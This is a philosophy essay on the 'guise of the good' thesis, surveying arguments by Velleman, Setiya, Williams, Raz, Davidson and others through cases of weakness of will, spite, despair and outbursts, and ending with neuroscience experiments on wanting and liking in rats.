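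7. So desiring something isn't judging it to be good.

The sixth step is a hypothesis that Velleman supports by comparing desires with wishes. I can wish that I had been born in ancient Rome, but I can't desire it, because I know it is impossible. He sees no similar evidence that desire is limited to what is worth bringing about. He accepts saying that people regard what they desire "as good" if this means only that they regard it as something to be brought about. He compares this to treating someone like dirt, which involves no judgment about soil, and says that treating something as good in this sense likewise involves no value judgment.

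Velleman concludes that the traditional theory describes one earnest kind of agent and leaves out people who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk". For example, he thinks someone in a playful mood tends to want to do things she sees no particular value in.

Tenenbaum can accept that desires aren't judgments, because he compares them with appearances. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a desire could present its object as good without aiming to get anything right. This reply succeeds against the fifth step if the thesis requires only an appearance of good, but it doesn't show that desires are such appearances. If I feel drawn to a second glass of wine, Velleman can say that my desire consists only in being drawn to it.

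Gregory gives a reason to doubt the sixth step. Nobody could pay you to believe that grass is blue or to *want* to eat a saucer of mud. He thinks we can't form beliefs for money because beliefs aim at truth, so desires probably aim at something too. (If someone paid you to *eat* the mud, you might want to eat it, but then you would have a reason to eat it.) This is some evidence that desires have an aim, but we can't feel hungry or fall asleep for money either, and hunger and sleep don't aim at getting anything right.

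Velleman later proposed that action does have an aim of its own, self-understanding. Tenenbaum objects that such an aim is supposed to be both something we always pursue and a standard for our actions. If I could become rich by understanding myself slightly less, it is unclear why I shouldn't. This question doesn't arise if the aim is the good, because an exchange worth making would be a good one to make. Tenenbaum's objection therefore works against Velleman's proposal, but it doesn't affect opponents who think that action has no such aim.

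### Setiya on explaining and justifying

Setiya is one of these opponents. His argument concerns acting for a reason, and he agrees with Anscombe that the agent's own view of her action matters. But he thinks that all she needs is a belief about what *explains* her action, not one about what *justifies* it. Tenenbaum's version of the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing and why.
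2. The reason she has to know is the one that explains her action.
3. A reason can explain an action without being a good reason for it.
4. So she can know what her reason is and also know that it is a bad one.

Setiya imagines a father who runs out of a burning house without warning or rescuing his family. As Orsi reports the case, the father can consistently say that he can't justify fleeing and that the danger isn't a good reason for him to flee, but that it is his reason for fleeing.

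Believing that something explains your action may not be enough to make it your reason for acting. In *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, Boswell describes Freudian Dave, who kneels because of unconscious beliefs and drives. If Dave's analyst convinced him of this, he would know why he kneels, but the explanation still wouldn't be his reason for kneeling. Setiya can answer that the father's belief is different because it both represents the danger as his reason for fleeing and helps to make him flee. Setiya calls this a "desire-like belief".

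Setiya's account also explains why, when I do something intentionally, I know, or at least believe, that I am doing it. Seeing good in the action doesn't explain this, because I can think I have a good reason to write to my aunt while I'm watching television instead. But if I believe that I'm writing to her *because* it is her birthday, I also believe that I'm writing to her. This shows that seeing good in an action isn't enough for acting on that good, which a defender of the thesis can accept. To refute the thesis, Setiya needs to show that seeing good in the action isn't necessary.

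Kirwin and Tenenbaum both reply that what is true of other people may not be true of ourselves, which blocks the inference from the third step to the fourth. The father's case is meant to avoid this objection, since he is talking about his own reason and seems to make sense.

Gregory's better reply is that the father does believe he has some reason to flee, since fleeing may save his life. The father won't say so because this reason is insignificant next to his reasons to go back. If this is right, the father sees some good in fleeing, and he is a counterexample only to the stronger view that people always do what they judge best.

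Gregory and Tenenbaum note that Setiya doesn't think examples can refute the thesis by themselves. Kirwin's shopper is a harder case for defenders, because the shopper thinks her reason is worthless. Setiya can say that she knows why she is buying what she does, and that acting for a reason requires nothing more.

Setiya also rejects the guise of the good in order to oppose philosophers who try to derive what we have reason to do from the nature of intentional action. In *Reasons without rationalism*, he argues that they either wrongly assume the guise of the good or rely on dubious views about intention and motivation. He thinks what we have reason to do depends on virtues of character, such as justice and benevolence. If he is right, a cruel person may act for bad reasons without failing at anything she was trying to do.

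### Williams's extra step

Bernard Williams briefly criticised the thesis in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, without offering a rival theory of action. He thought it takes an "extra step" to go from wanting something to thinking it good. He was rejecting the first premise of one attempt to derive morality from what every rational agent must accept. The premise is that if I want various things, I must think they are good. Since I need freedom to get them, I must think my freedom is good too, and from there it seems a short step to recognising that other people's freedom is good.

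Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, finds three arguments for this in the passage. One concerns personal ends. Williams thinks that calling something good implies that others could recognise it as good, but a football fan can want her team to win without supposing that anyone else should see its winning as good.

A defender may say that the fan sees her team's winning as good *for her*. Williams replies that what is good for someone concerns her longer-term interests or well-being, and that some wants have only immediate ends. I can want to kick a pile of leaves without thinking about my well-being.

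Orsi's remaining argument is about someone who puts all the value in her life into one desire. A nun, for example, might put it all into living a spiritual and celibate life but still sometimes want sex. If she sees good in whatever she desires, she puts some value into sex too. So the thesis seems to imply that someone who puts all value into one desire can have no other desires, which is absurd.

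Defenders can reply that sex merely *appears* good to the nun, while she *judges* that only her spiritual life is worth pursuing. Orsi objects that if this appearance is a way of valuing sex, she still has conflicting values, and if it isn't, the word "good" adds nothing to the theory. He makes the same objection to the attitude version.

This objection seems too quick. Someone who knows the stick is straight doesn't have two opinions about its shape, although it looks bent. Similarly, other things can look good to the nun even though she endorses only one as valuable. Orsi concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, but he thinks it shifts the burden of proof onto defenders. It will mainly persuade people who already think we can desire something that doesn't appear good to us at all.

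Defenders might also look for a kind of goodness that suits the fan and the leaf-kicker. Orsi considers a good that holds only for *my* life, and not for the life of anyone exactly like me, and a good that holds only here and now. He thinks both look like inventions to save the thesis. He also considers "subjective value", on which the good I see in kicking the leaves is that I find it good. But you can then ask what I find good about it, which is the question we started with.

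The leaf-kicker can answer more simply that kicking leaves is fun. Orsi thinks that seeing a passing pleasure as good for me means seeing it as improving my life, as far as it goes. But I can look forward to a pleasure without thinking about my life, and the agreeable is one of the ordinary forms of good. So the argument from immediate ends fails for things we want because they are pleasant. The fan is a harder case, since supporting her team may make her miserable. She might say that all fans have a reason to want their own teams to win, but Williams would answer that she can want her team to win without thinking this.

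### Reasons instead of goodness

Gregory agrees with the critics that we can desire things we don't see as good, but he thinks we only desire to do what we believe we have some reason to do.

Gregory takes one of his examples from Jonathan Dancy. Suppose I promise my children that, if they do their homework without fuss, I will tie my right shoelaces before my left ones on alternate days. On a day for the right shoe, I may think that I *ought* to tie it first but that doing so has no value of any kind. I can still want to do it. More generally, Gregory says, some people believe that doing their duty isn't always good, and it would be absurd to say that they can't want to do it when they think it isn't.

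Raz would reply that someone who thinks they have a reason to do something must believe there is some value in it, unless they are confused about what a reason is. Gregory points out that a claim about all desires has to cover confused people too. His point is strong, because many philosophers deny that every reason depends on a value, and they seem to know what "reason" means.

Gregory also thinks his view explains why we can't desire what we know to be impossible, a limit on desire that Velleman used to argue against the guise of the good. If we can have a reason to do only what we are able to do, then we can't believe we have a reason to do something we think impossible, and so we can't desire to do it. But this explanation works only for people who accept that principle about reasons. On Gregory's view, someone who mistakenly thinks she has a reason to do the impossible should be able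 to desire it.

Replacing goodness with reasons doesn't help much against Velleman's main argument. If desire doesn't aim to be correct about what is worth bringing about, it probably doesn't aim to be correct about what we have reason to do either. His point about small children also applies, because a child who wants a biscuit may understand neither what a reason is nor what it is for something to be worth wanting.

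Setiya's argument is about reasons, so it applies directly to Gregory's view. Gregory's reply about the father relies on the idea that people don't mention very weak reasons. He says the same about Raz's man who plays at being a fish. If the man says he is doing it for no real reason, we can suppose he has a very weak one. Gregory admits that defenders of the guise of the good could equally say that people don't mention very small goods.

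This strategy could make the guise of reasons trivial. Gregory himself complains that if we attribute value judgments to people solely because of what they desire, the guise of the good explains nothing. Suppose the radio man sincerely says nothing counts in favour of turning on radios. If Gregory attributes a weak reason to him just because he wants to turn them on, the same complaint applies. If he doesn't, he has to deny that the man wants to turn them on, which is no easier to defend than saying the man must see some good in it.

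The guise of reasons seems to fit Williams's view better, since Williams says that not every reason for action rests on an evaluation. But Orsi argues that having a reason also involves commitments about other people. If I have a reason to win a tennis match, I expect my opponent to recognise it, and I must accept that anyone in exactly my position would have the same reason. He thinks personal and immediate ends needn't come with such commitments. Gregory could say that wanting something involves a special kind of reason that lacks these commitments, but this would be as artificial as the special kinds of goodness. He could also say that people have these commitments and often get them wrong, but it would be surprising if ordinary wants involved so many mistakes.

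Orsi doesn't consider this conclusive, and for many personal ends the commitment seems small. I can easily admit, for example, that my opponent has a reason to win too. It is less obvious that someone who kicks leaves on a whim has any view about what others in her position have reason to do.

Yao proposes a different limit on desire. Defenders of the guise of the good use the saucer of mud example to show that some supposed desires are unintelligible. Yet some of them also say that the thesis is purely formal and doesn't restrict what a person can see as good. Yao argues that these claims conflict, because if someone could see anything as good, the thesis wouldn't explain why wanting mud is any stranger than wanting coffee.

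According to Yao, we can desire only what human beings find naturally attractive, an idea from Aristotle's remarks about what is naturally pleasant. Things that don't attract us at all are *adesirable* rather than *undesirable*, and we can't desire them whether or not they seem good. This would explain why the man who just wants a saucer of mud baffles us, even if other people can want things without seeing any good in them.

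A defender of the guise of the good who counts the agreeable as a form of good may think that Yao has only renamed a kind of good. Yao replies that showing that whatever attracts us is good, or even seems good, would take a further theory of value. For example, someone may find it attractive to watch a rival fail, but that doesn't settle whether she sees anything good in it.

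## Weakness of will, spite, despair and outbursts as tests

Theories of desire don't settle whether a person who enjoys watching a rival fail sees anything good in it, so critics of the guise of the good also appeal to cases. Their best-known examples are people who do what they think is worse, act from spite, lose heart in despair or lash out in anger. Some of these cases concern only desire, so they don't challenge the thesis about action. Others show only that people don't always do what they judge best.

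### Socrates on being overcome by pleasure

In the *Protagoras*, Socrates attacks the common opinion that people often know what is best but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. He first argues that those who say this call pleasant things bad only when they lead to greater pains or prevent greater pleasures. So for them "good" and "pleasant" are two names for the same thing. (Scholars dispute whether Socrates agrees.)

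Socrates then substitutes "good" for "pleasure". Suppose a man eats too much, knowing it is bad for him, because pleasure overcomes him. If pleasure is the good, then he does something he knows is bad because *good* overcomes him, which Socrates calls ridiculous. The good in the meal must be smaller than the bad that follows, or overeating wouldn't be a mistake, and Socrates thinks nobody would knowingly accept such an exchange.

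Socrates concludes that the man has measured badly. Things look bigger when they are close, and tonight's meal looks bigger than tomorrow's stomach ache for the same reason. Socrates therefore holds that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, which skill in measuring would cure. In his view, nobody willingly goes after what they believe to be bad, or chooses the greater of two evils when they could have the lesser.

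The argument depends on its premise about pleasure. If the pleasure of eating and the good of health are different kinds of good, the man gets something from the meal that health wouldn't give him, and his choice is no longer absurd. Socrates also assumes that we want things in proportion to the good we expect from them. This can be false even if there is only one kind of good, since someone can know that ten pounds next week is more than five pounds today and still want the five pounds more.

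### Davidson's three principles

Davidson made a similar assumption explicit in his 1970 paper "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" He found three principles hard to deny, although they seem inconsistent:

1. If an agent wants to do x more than she wants to do y, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do x if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If an agent judges that it would be better to do x than y, then she wants to do x more than she wants to do y.
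3. Some people intentionally do one thing while judging that, all things considered, something else they could do would be better.

According to the first two principles, a person who judges x better than y will do x if she intentionally does either. The third seems to imply that some people who make this judgment intentionally do y instead.

Weakness of will doesn't always involve giving in to pleasure. In one of Davidson's examples, a man has just relaxed in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up would spoil his calm and perhaps his sleep. He judges that, all things considered, he would do better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

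Davidson keeps all three principles by distinguishing conditional judgments from all-out ones. A conditional judgment compares two actions in light of certain considerations. He writes it like this:

pf(*a* is better than *b*, *r*)

This means that the considerations *r* favour, prima facie, the claim that *a* is better than *b*. Let *a* be staying in bed and *b* be brushing. Staying in bed is better in light of the man's comfort, and brushing is better in light of his dental health. He can accept both judgments, just as someone can think that the red sky makes a dry day likely and the falling barometer makes rain likely.

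The man's judgment that staying in bed is better, all things considered, is also conditional. It only replaces *r* with *e*, everything he considers relevant:

pf(*a* is better than *b*, *e*)

This doesn't entail the all-out judgment that *a* is better than *b*, and Davidson's second principle concerns only all-out judgments. So the man can judge all-out that brushing is better, and get up, without contradicting himself. Davidson still considers him irrational, because we should do what we judge best in light of all the available reasons, much as a forecaster should use all her evidence.

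This lets Davidson treat intentions as evaluative judgments, but Tenenbaum reports the objection that people often act against their all-out judgments too. In his example, someone watches a whole season of her favourite series instead of studying for an exam. She may say that studying would be better, without adding "given these considerations". Davidson has to say that she judges all-out that watching is better, though the main evidence for this is that she is watching.

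Tenenbaum thinks defenders can avoid this by dropping the comparison. The student only has to conclude that watching is *good*, not that it is better than studying. She is irrational because she relies on an appearance she has reason to discount, like someone who believes a rumour while knowing its source is unreliable. On the attitude version of the thesis, her conclusion isn't a belief, so she can still believe that studying is best.

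Someone who watches something instead of studying can see some good in watching and still judge that studying is better. Weakness of will therefore counts against Socrates' view that people do what they judge best overall, but not against the claim that they see some good in what they do. Raz words the thesis so that it covers people who are convinced they are choosing the lesser good or the greater evil.

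Some weak-willed people may deny seeing even this much good. Orsi describes a smoker who judges smoking bad in every respect, including the pleasure she gets from it. If the thesis requires her to *believe* that smoking is good in some respect, she is a counterexample. Orsi replies that smoking may still *appear* good to her, just as one of two equal lines still looks longer in the Müller-Lyer illusion after we have measured them. Saemi's *Aiming at the good* (2015) also defends a version of the thesis on which people can do something while recognising that it is bad.

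The comparison with illusions explains the smoker's temptation better than her smoking. A carpenter who has measured the two lines won't cut his wood as if one were longer, but the smoker acts on an appearance that she rejects. This is compatible with the thesis, but we need some evidence of the appearance besides her lighting the cigarette.

### The squash player and Milton's Satan

Gary Watson describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, but sees no good in doing so. The player need not act on this desire, so the case is a potential counterexample only to the thesis about desire. Raz can accept it because he defends the thesis only for intentions. Tenenbaum applies the thesis to desires as well, and he replies that hitting the opponent *appears* good to the player, although the player knows it isn't.

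Whether this is plausible depends on what the desire is like. Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that anger is a desire for revenge for an apparent slight, and that angry people enjoy the thought of getting it. If the player is angry in this way, the blow attracts him as revenge, and he would probably lose interest if he learned that his opponent would enjoy being hit. But another player might feel only a sudden urge to swing his arm, without thinking of revenge or anything else attractive about the blow. Saying that the blow appears good to him would add nothing to our description of the urge. He is a counterexample if a bare urge counts as a desire, and defenders who deny that it does need a reason other than protecting their thesis.

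If the player did hit his opponent, the thesis about action would have to cover that case too. Raz discusses a similar attack, in which Brian punches and kicks a man in the street for being a foreigner. When asked why that is a reason, Brian says it just is. Raz gives the same answer as for the racist who wants to keep his race pure. Brian is badly wrong about what is good, but he still treats his victim's origin as a point in favour of the attack.

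Milton's Satan seems harder to reconcile with the thesis. In *Paradise Lost*, after giving up hope of returning to heaven, he says, "Evil, be thou my good." If he pursues evil only because it is evil, he is a counterexample to the thesis about both desire and action.

Anscombe thinks that if Satan pursues something because it is bad, we can still ask him what is good about its being bad. He might answer that goodness is impotent, slavish and inglorious, and that by choosing evil he keeps his "intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness" of his will. Velleman objects that this would be "a rather sappy Satan" (quoted in Orsi), because he would still love the good.

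Milton's next line supports Anscombe. Satan says that through evil he will at least hold "divided empire with Heaven's King". He wants to rule and hopes to do so through evil. Velleman's objection also relies on a rather broad idea of loving the good. A gangster may see something good in having power over people without being sappy.

Velleman could replace Milton's character with a Satan who cares nothing about freedom or power and does evil only because it is bad. Tenenbaum doubts that this Satan would pursue badness as such. The character doesn't seem drawn to foul food, badly played music or boring activities, which are also bad. He apparently wants *moral* evil, so he must find something in it that he doesn't find in other bad things.

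Velleman could reply that this Satan is simply disposed to do what is morally bad. But then Satan resembles the man who turns on radios. He is no longer rebelling, because rebellion would give him a point in doing evil. We can describe such a creature, but he gives critics no stronger argument than the radio man did.

Orsi discusses two further replies. Raz grants that perverse people don't act for reasons, but says we can understand them because we can see how someone might deliberately invert values and be attracted to being contrary. David Sussman thinks they do act for reasons, but in a way that damages their own agency, because rejecting justification cuts them off from the social life that sustains their ability to act. Setiya asks in response whether a community of perverse agents couldn't thrive. Both replies concede that some agents pursue things without seeing any good in them.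 Defenders don't need that concession to explain Milton's Satan, though they may need it for the imagined one.

### Seeing the good and not being moved

The philosopher Michael Stocker complained in 1979 that most philosophers thought "the good and only the good attracts". This phrase combines two claims. That *only* the good attracts people is roughly the guise of the good, and that the good attracts people is its converse. Both can be false, but they need different counterexamples:

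| | She wants it | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| She sees good in it | Fits both claims | Refutes the converse |
| She sees no good in it | Refutes the guise of the good | Fits both claims |

Stocker's cases of despair mostly belong in the top right corner. He points out that people who are exhausted, ill, apathetic or in despair may see all the good they could do and still lack the will or interest to do it. They need not think it has become less good.

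These cases also threaten Davidson's second principle, that someone who judges one action better than another wants to do it more. A woman in despair may judge it better to visit her sister than to stay at home, yet have no stronger desire to visit than to stay. If so, the principle is false, and we can explain weakness of will without supposing that weak-willed people make two kinds of judgment. Socrates' argument in the *Protagoras* is open to the same objection.

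Defenders who also accept the converse can say the woman still *believes* the visit would be good, but it no longer *appears* good to her. Similarly, someone with a heavy cold may believe the soup is delicious although she can't taste it. This is a reasonable account of some depressed people, who say that everything has gone flat. But these defenders need evidence that the visit no longer appears good to her, other than her not wanting to visit her sister.

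On an older explanation, a good might not move someone because she thinks she can't reach it. *The Roots of Despair*, which discusses despair as a failure of religious hope, says that a despairing person treats a future good as closed off forever, which explains why she doesn't try to reach it. Velleman likewise held that we can't desire what we know to be impossible. This explanation fits a patient who no longer believes she can recover, but not the woman who agrees that she could easily visit her sister this afternoon.

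Stocker also describes cases that threaten the guise of the good itself. According to Yao, Stocker thinks someone in a foul or desperate mood might want to destroy something precious to himself or others, and aim at whatever strikes him as bad. Suppose a painter burns his best canvas in such a mood. He may see some good in burning it, such as no longer having to hope that anyone will buy it, or hurting the people who ignored him. Kierkegaard compares a defiantly despairing person to a slip of the pen that refuses to let the author correct it, so that it can stand as proof that the author is a bad writer. *Demonic despair under the guise of the good?* (Fremstedal 2019) sets Kierkegaard and Anscombe against Velleman on this kind of despair. Kierkegaard's example fits Anscombe's view, because the despairing person wants to be evidence against his creator, and his misery makes him that evidence.

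A quieter kind of despair is harder to explain. A man might see no point in anything but still get up, go to work and answer his emails. A defender of the thesis can say that he does this as the lesser evil, to avoid awkward questions, and this is probably true of many people. But he may sincerely say that he doesn't care about the questions either, and that he goes to work because he always has. Unlike someone absent-mindedly stroking his hair, he has to think about what to write in the emails. If this description is accurate, he acts intentionally and sees no good in what he does. He would then be a counterexample to the thesis that every intentional action aims at a perceived good, whereas Stocker's main cases refute its converse.

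### Outbursts

In her 1991 paper "Arational Actions", Rosalind Hursthouse discusses a woman who, in a wave of hatred for another woman, scratches out the eyes in that woman's photograph. Her other examples include people jumping for joy and tearing their clothes in grief. Hursthouse calls an action arational if the agent does it intentionally but not for a reason, and would not have done it without being in the grip of an emotion.

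Her main target is the Humean view that a desire and a suitable belief explain every intentional action. On that view, the woman would need to believe something like "scratching this photograph will hurt her", and it would be silly to attribute that belief to her. But if the woman scratches out the eyes for no reason at all, she probably doesn't do it for any good she sees in it, so she is also a counterexample to the guise of the good.

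Tenenbaum replies that an action can seem good even if its outcome doesn't. He imagines a jealous lover who smashes a picture of his beloved. The lover needn't see any good in having a broken picture, but he may see some good in breaking it. In Hursthouse's example, the woman scratches the eyes rather than the corner of the photograph, and scratching a stranger's photograph wouldn't satisfy her. This suggests that the act has some point for her, though it isn't a means to anything. Hursthouse can answer that hatred explains why the woman chose that photograph and those eyes, so we needn't add that scratching them seemed good to her.

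Raz makes a larger concession. He thinks outbursts such as kicking the nearest object in anger don't conform to the thesis, and he adds two other exceptions. Jane, acting on a hypnotist's suggestion, puts on a dress, takes it off and returns it to the wardrobe. Rachel, a kleptomaniac, steals a tin of pickled gherkins from a supermarket. Both women know what they are doing and control their movements, but say they saw no reason to do it. Raz believes them and still counts their actions as intentional.

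Raz denies that such cases refute the thesis, because actions can be more or less intentional. Jane's purpose comes from the hypnotist and Rachel's from her condition, which explains both why they see no good in what they do and why their actions are less than fully their own. Raz explains the other exceptions the same way. People have less control over what they do in outbursts. When they stroke their hair while thinking, their attention is elsewhere, and they wouldn't mind if the movement changed or stopped. He says a theory of action without exceptions would worry him, since it would probably have missed something important.

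This treatment is sensible for a swear word that slips out when someone hits her thumb, but less convincing for the photograph, because the woman has to hold it still, find the eyes and press hard enough to scratch them out. Raz himself thinks kicking a ball takes attention, and that nobody gives it that attention unless she sees some point in the kick. Critics will say the radio man attends to the knob but sees no point in turning it.

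So outbursts refute the claim that every intentional action aims at a perceived good. Tenenbaum's reply covers some of them, but it is hard to believe that everyone who jumps for joy has a view about the value of jumping. Raz can still hold that *fully* intentional actions aim at a perceived good, provided he can identify them without first asking whether the agent saw any good in them.

### Finding a good afterwards

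Critics can complain that defenders have a way to explain any case. Defenders attribute a plausible good to the agent when they can find one, and call the action an exception when they can't. Raz even applies the thesis to cultures whose values we can't understand. He says that people in such a culture can't be counterexamples, because we would have to understand them first.

Raz's most difficult exception is the case of Jamie. A horrible accident has just happened outside Jamie's window. He can't help the injured, and he knows the sight will disgust him. He could stay away, but he goes to the window and looks, which makes him feel sick. He says he had no reason to look. Raz admits that Jane's and Rachel's actions fall short of being fully intentional in a way that Jamie's doesn't.

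Raz suggests that Jamie may be confused about what a reason is, and so not realise that satisfying an urge can be one. Or Jamie may know that looking will relieve his tension, and probably give him some pleasure, but disapprove of himself too much to admit it. Either explanation could be true. But Raz also says that Jamie's decision to look *shows* that he takes it to have some value. If so, we are using the action as evidence that it fits the thesis, when we wanted to test whether it does.

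Raz's comparison with Johnny's belief that his bachelor brother is unmarried doesn't help here, because we can check that belief in another way, by asking Johnny whether he expects to meet his brother's wife at Christmas. Raz accepts a version of this point, since he says that we don't attribute beliefs from a single indicator. For the man who plays at being a fish, Raz relies partly on the fact that playing is obviously fun and that nothing else explains the splashing. But this only shows that there was a good the man could have seen, which doesn't establish that he saw it.

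A better test would offer the agent another way to get the supposed good. If Jamie looks because he is curious, a neighbour's detailed description should make him less eager to look. If he only wants to get rid of the urge, he should be just as happy to take a pill that removes it. If neither offer makes any difference, neither curiosity nor relief from the urge was his reason for looking. The defender can suggest another good, but she should say in advance what we should observe if she is right.

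Such tests show what Jamie wants, but a Humean can accept all their results without agreeing that Jamie sees anything good in it. So we also need a way to tell evaluating something from wanting it. Yao gives the example of someone drawn to people who are charming in conversation. She may become very good at telling charm from flattery without thinking that charm is good. Suppose we offered her a pill that would painlessly end her interest in charm. If she thinks she would then be missing something worthwhile, she probably sees some good in charm. If she is indifferent to losing the interest, she may only be attracted to charm. We could also ask whether she would mention charm when advising a friend about whom to spend time with, and whether she would want her children to appreciate it.

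None of these signs is conclusive. You can be glad to lose your appetite before a long journey and still see some good in eating when you are hungry. As Raz points out, some things are worth having largely because we want them. People also deceive themselves, as he suspects Jamie does. We should therefore look for several signs that agree, at times when the person isn't acting on the desire, so that we don't use the action itself as evidence of its motive.

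The thesis that every intentional action aims at a perceived good would then be testable. Strong evidence against it would be a person who does something attentively and could have refrained, and whose action isn't explained by hypnosis or compulsion. When she is calm, she consistently says that there is nothing good in it. No substitute satisfies her, and she wouldn't feel any loss if the desire disappeared. Research on addiction has found people who meet some of these conditions, though it is often unclear how freely they could have refrained.

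Defenders of the attitude version may reply that her evaluation is part of her intention and need not affect what she says or chooses when she is calm. They should then say what else would show that she doesn't take the action to be good. If nothing could, then saying that she takes it to be good adds nothing to saying that she did it on purpose.

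## Animals, infants and the science of wanting

We can't ask a dog whether, in a calm moment, it still sees anything good in chasing cars, and a toddler can't tell us much more. But both want things, and critics of the guise of the good use this against it:

1. Toddlers and many animals want things.
2. To see something as good, one needs the concept of good.
3. Toddlers and animals lack that concept.
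4. So wanting something doesn't require seeing it as good.

Velleman's point about the small child extends to animals. As Tenenbaum notes in his handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good*, the content version seems to imply that children and animals have no desires, or at least none like ours.

Comparing desires with appearances doesn't obviously explain how a toddler can want something without having the concept of good. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good*, points out that on the usual view, seeing a chocolate bar in a lunchbox requires the same concepts as believing it is there. So if the chocolate looks good to a toddler, she must already have the concept of good. But Velleman thinks we teach children this concept by training desires they already have.

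### Limiting the thesis to rational action

A defender can accept the argument and claim only that rational agents act for a perceived good. Raz's version, which covers only intentions, comes close to this. But a toddler who pushes a chair across the kitchen and climbs on it to reach the biscuits seems to do so on purpose. To exclude her, the defender must limit the thesis to agents who can ask whether their actions are worth doing.

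We saw that leaving desires out of the thesis makes it hard to explain why they carry weight in our reasoning. Hawkins raises another problem. She thinks the experience of wanting something stays much the same throughout our lives, although adults can want things that toddlers can't, such as to be a detective. This experience makes it natural to say that a desired thing seems good. But if a toddler can have the experience without seeing any good in a biscuit, the experience gives us no reason to think that an adult sees any good in it either. Boyle and Lavin could answer that reason transforms an adult's desires, because she can ask whether to eat the biscuit, but she usually wants it before she asks.

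### Seeing good without the concept

Hawkins instead denies that seeing something as good requires the concept of good. She borrows a model from José Luis Bermúdez's work on infants. Psychologists showed infants scenes in which one solid object seemed to pass through another, and recorded looks of surprise. Bermúdez infers that infants are sensitive to how objects behave. He doesn't think they have the concept of a physical object yet, because they can't consider whether their expectations are correct. He also thinks this simpler way of seeing objects persists in adults, alongside their thoughts about objects.

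Hawkins suggests that feelings work in a similar way. On her analysis, judging something good means judging that there is a reason to respond to it positively, for example by pursuing or protecting it. A toddler can't make this judgment, but reaching for the biscuit may *feel* right to her, as a response that fits the biscuit. Hawkins calls this an evaluative impression, and she thinks adults have them too. In an example of Watson's, an exhausted mother suddenly wants to drown her screaming baby in the bath. She doesn't believe that this would be good, but she may briefly have an evaluative impression that doesn't involve her concept of good.

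This account avoids the objection and explains what toddlers and adults have in common. But Bermúdez could cite the infants' surprise, and it is unclear what similar evidence Hawkins could cite. If a toddler cries when someone takes her biscuit away, her crying shows that she wanted it, but not that reaching for it felt right to her. She may simply have been disposed to reach for it, which is all a Humean thinks desire requires.

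### The sheep and the wolf

Saemi also extends the thesis to animals, using a teleological account of attitudes such as desire, which explains them by their ends. Aquinas's older account includes animals in a different way. In question 78 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, he says that a sheep runs from a wolf because it perceives the wolf as an enemy, not because it dislikes the wolf's colour or shape. A bird collects straw because it is useful for building a nest, though it gives the bird's senses no pleasure. The eyes and ears don't detect usefulness or danger, so Aquinas thinks animals perceive these through a further power, the estimative power. It works by instinct in animals, while people have a counterpart that compares particular cases.

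A sheep can perceive something as harmful without having a concept of harm, even though Aquinas thinks that only people grasp an end *as* an end. But this leaves two theses. One is that a person wills things as good in general, and the other is that a bird wants a particular straw as useful for its nest. An argument for one needn't support the other.

A critic will also ask how we know that the sheep perceives danger, since it may just run from anything that looks like a wolf. The example of the bird suggests a partial test. We can check whether a need can make an animal want something that has never given it pleasure. This should be possible if animals can perceive usefulness, but not if they want only what they have enjoyed in the past.

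### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists have run something close to this test on rats. To interpret it, we need to distinguish what a rat wants from what it likes. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats do much the same, so researchers use these reactions to measure liking.

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe how they came to separate wanting from liking. In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that the brain chemical dopamine produces the pleasure of food and drugs, so Berridge and his colleagues expected rats without dopamine to stop liking sugar. They destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating dopamine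 systems made rats pursue food more without liking it more. Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine produces "wanting" (their quotation marks), a pull toward rewards and their cues that can affect people who aren't aware of it.

"Wanting" without liking is not necessarily wanting without an apparent good. Lip-licking is evidence of pleasure, which is only one kind of good. People want bitter medicine without liking it because they see that it is useful.

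*Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, makes the distinction more threatening to the guise of the good. (Carruthers refers readers to a 2013 paper by Richard Holton and Berridge that overlaps with his.) He thinks liking represents value without using the concept of good. If you like the thought of a swim, the swim seems good to you. So if you "want" something but don't like even the thought of it, nothing about it need seem good to you. In *On Valence*, Carruthers defends this account against a rival on which a pleasant feeling is more like the command "more of this!" If the rival is right, even liking doesn't present anything as good.

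### The salt experiment

In the salt experiment, reported in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Berridge trained twelve rats in a chamber where metal levers came out of the walls. When one lever appeared, a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats gaped in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. After at least fifty pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

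One night the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic the body's signals of a lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever as soon as it appeared and were sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever. They had not tasted salt in their new state, so they couldn't have learned that it now tasted good.

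Later that day, the researchers gave them the salt water again. Signs of liking were 40 times as high as on any previous day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. Several days later, when their salt levels had returned to normal, the lever was partly repulsive again.

Robinson and Berridge use a formula to explain this. Leaving out a term for later rewards, it says:

*pull of the cue = r + log κ*

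Here *r* is the value the rat has learned to expect, and *κ* represents the rat's present state. Normally *κ* is 1, so log *κ* is 0 and the cue is as repulsive as the rat has learned to find it. When the rat lacks salt, *κ* is much larger. For example, if *r* is −2 and log *κ* is 5, the cue's pull is −2 + 5 = 3. If the pull depended only on past rewards, the rat would have to taste salt again before the lever attracted it.

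But *κ* can't represent a general increase in enthusiasm, because then the third lever would also have become attractive. It must depend on what the lever is a sign of. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the rats relied on a memory of the salty taste, not on a memory of having enjoyed it.

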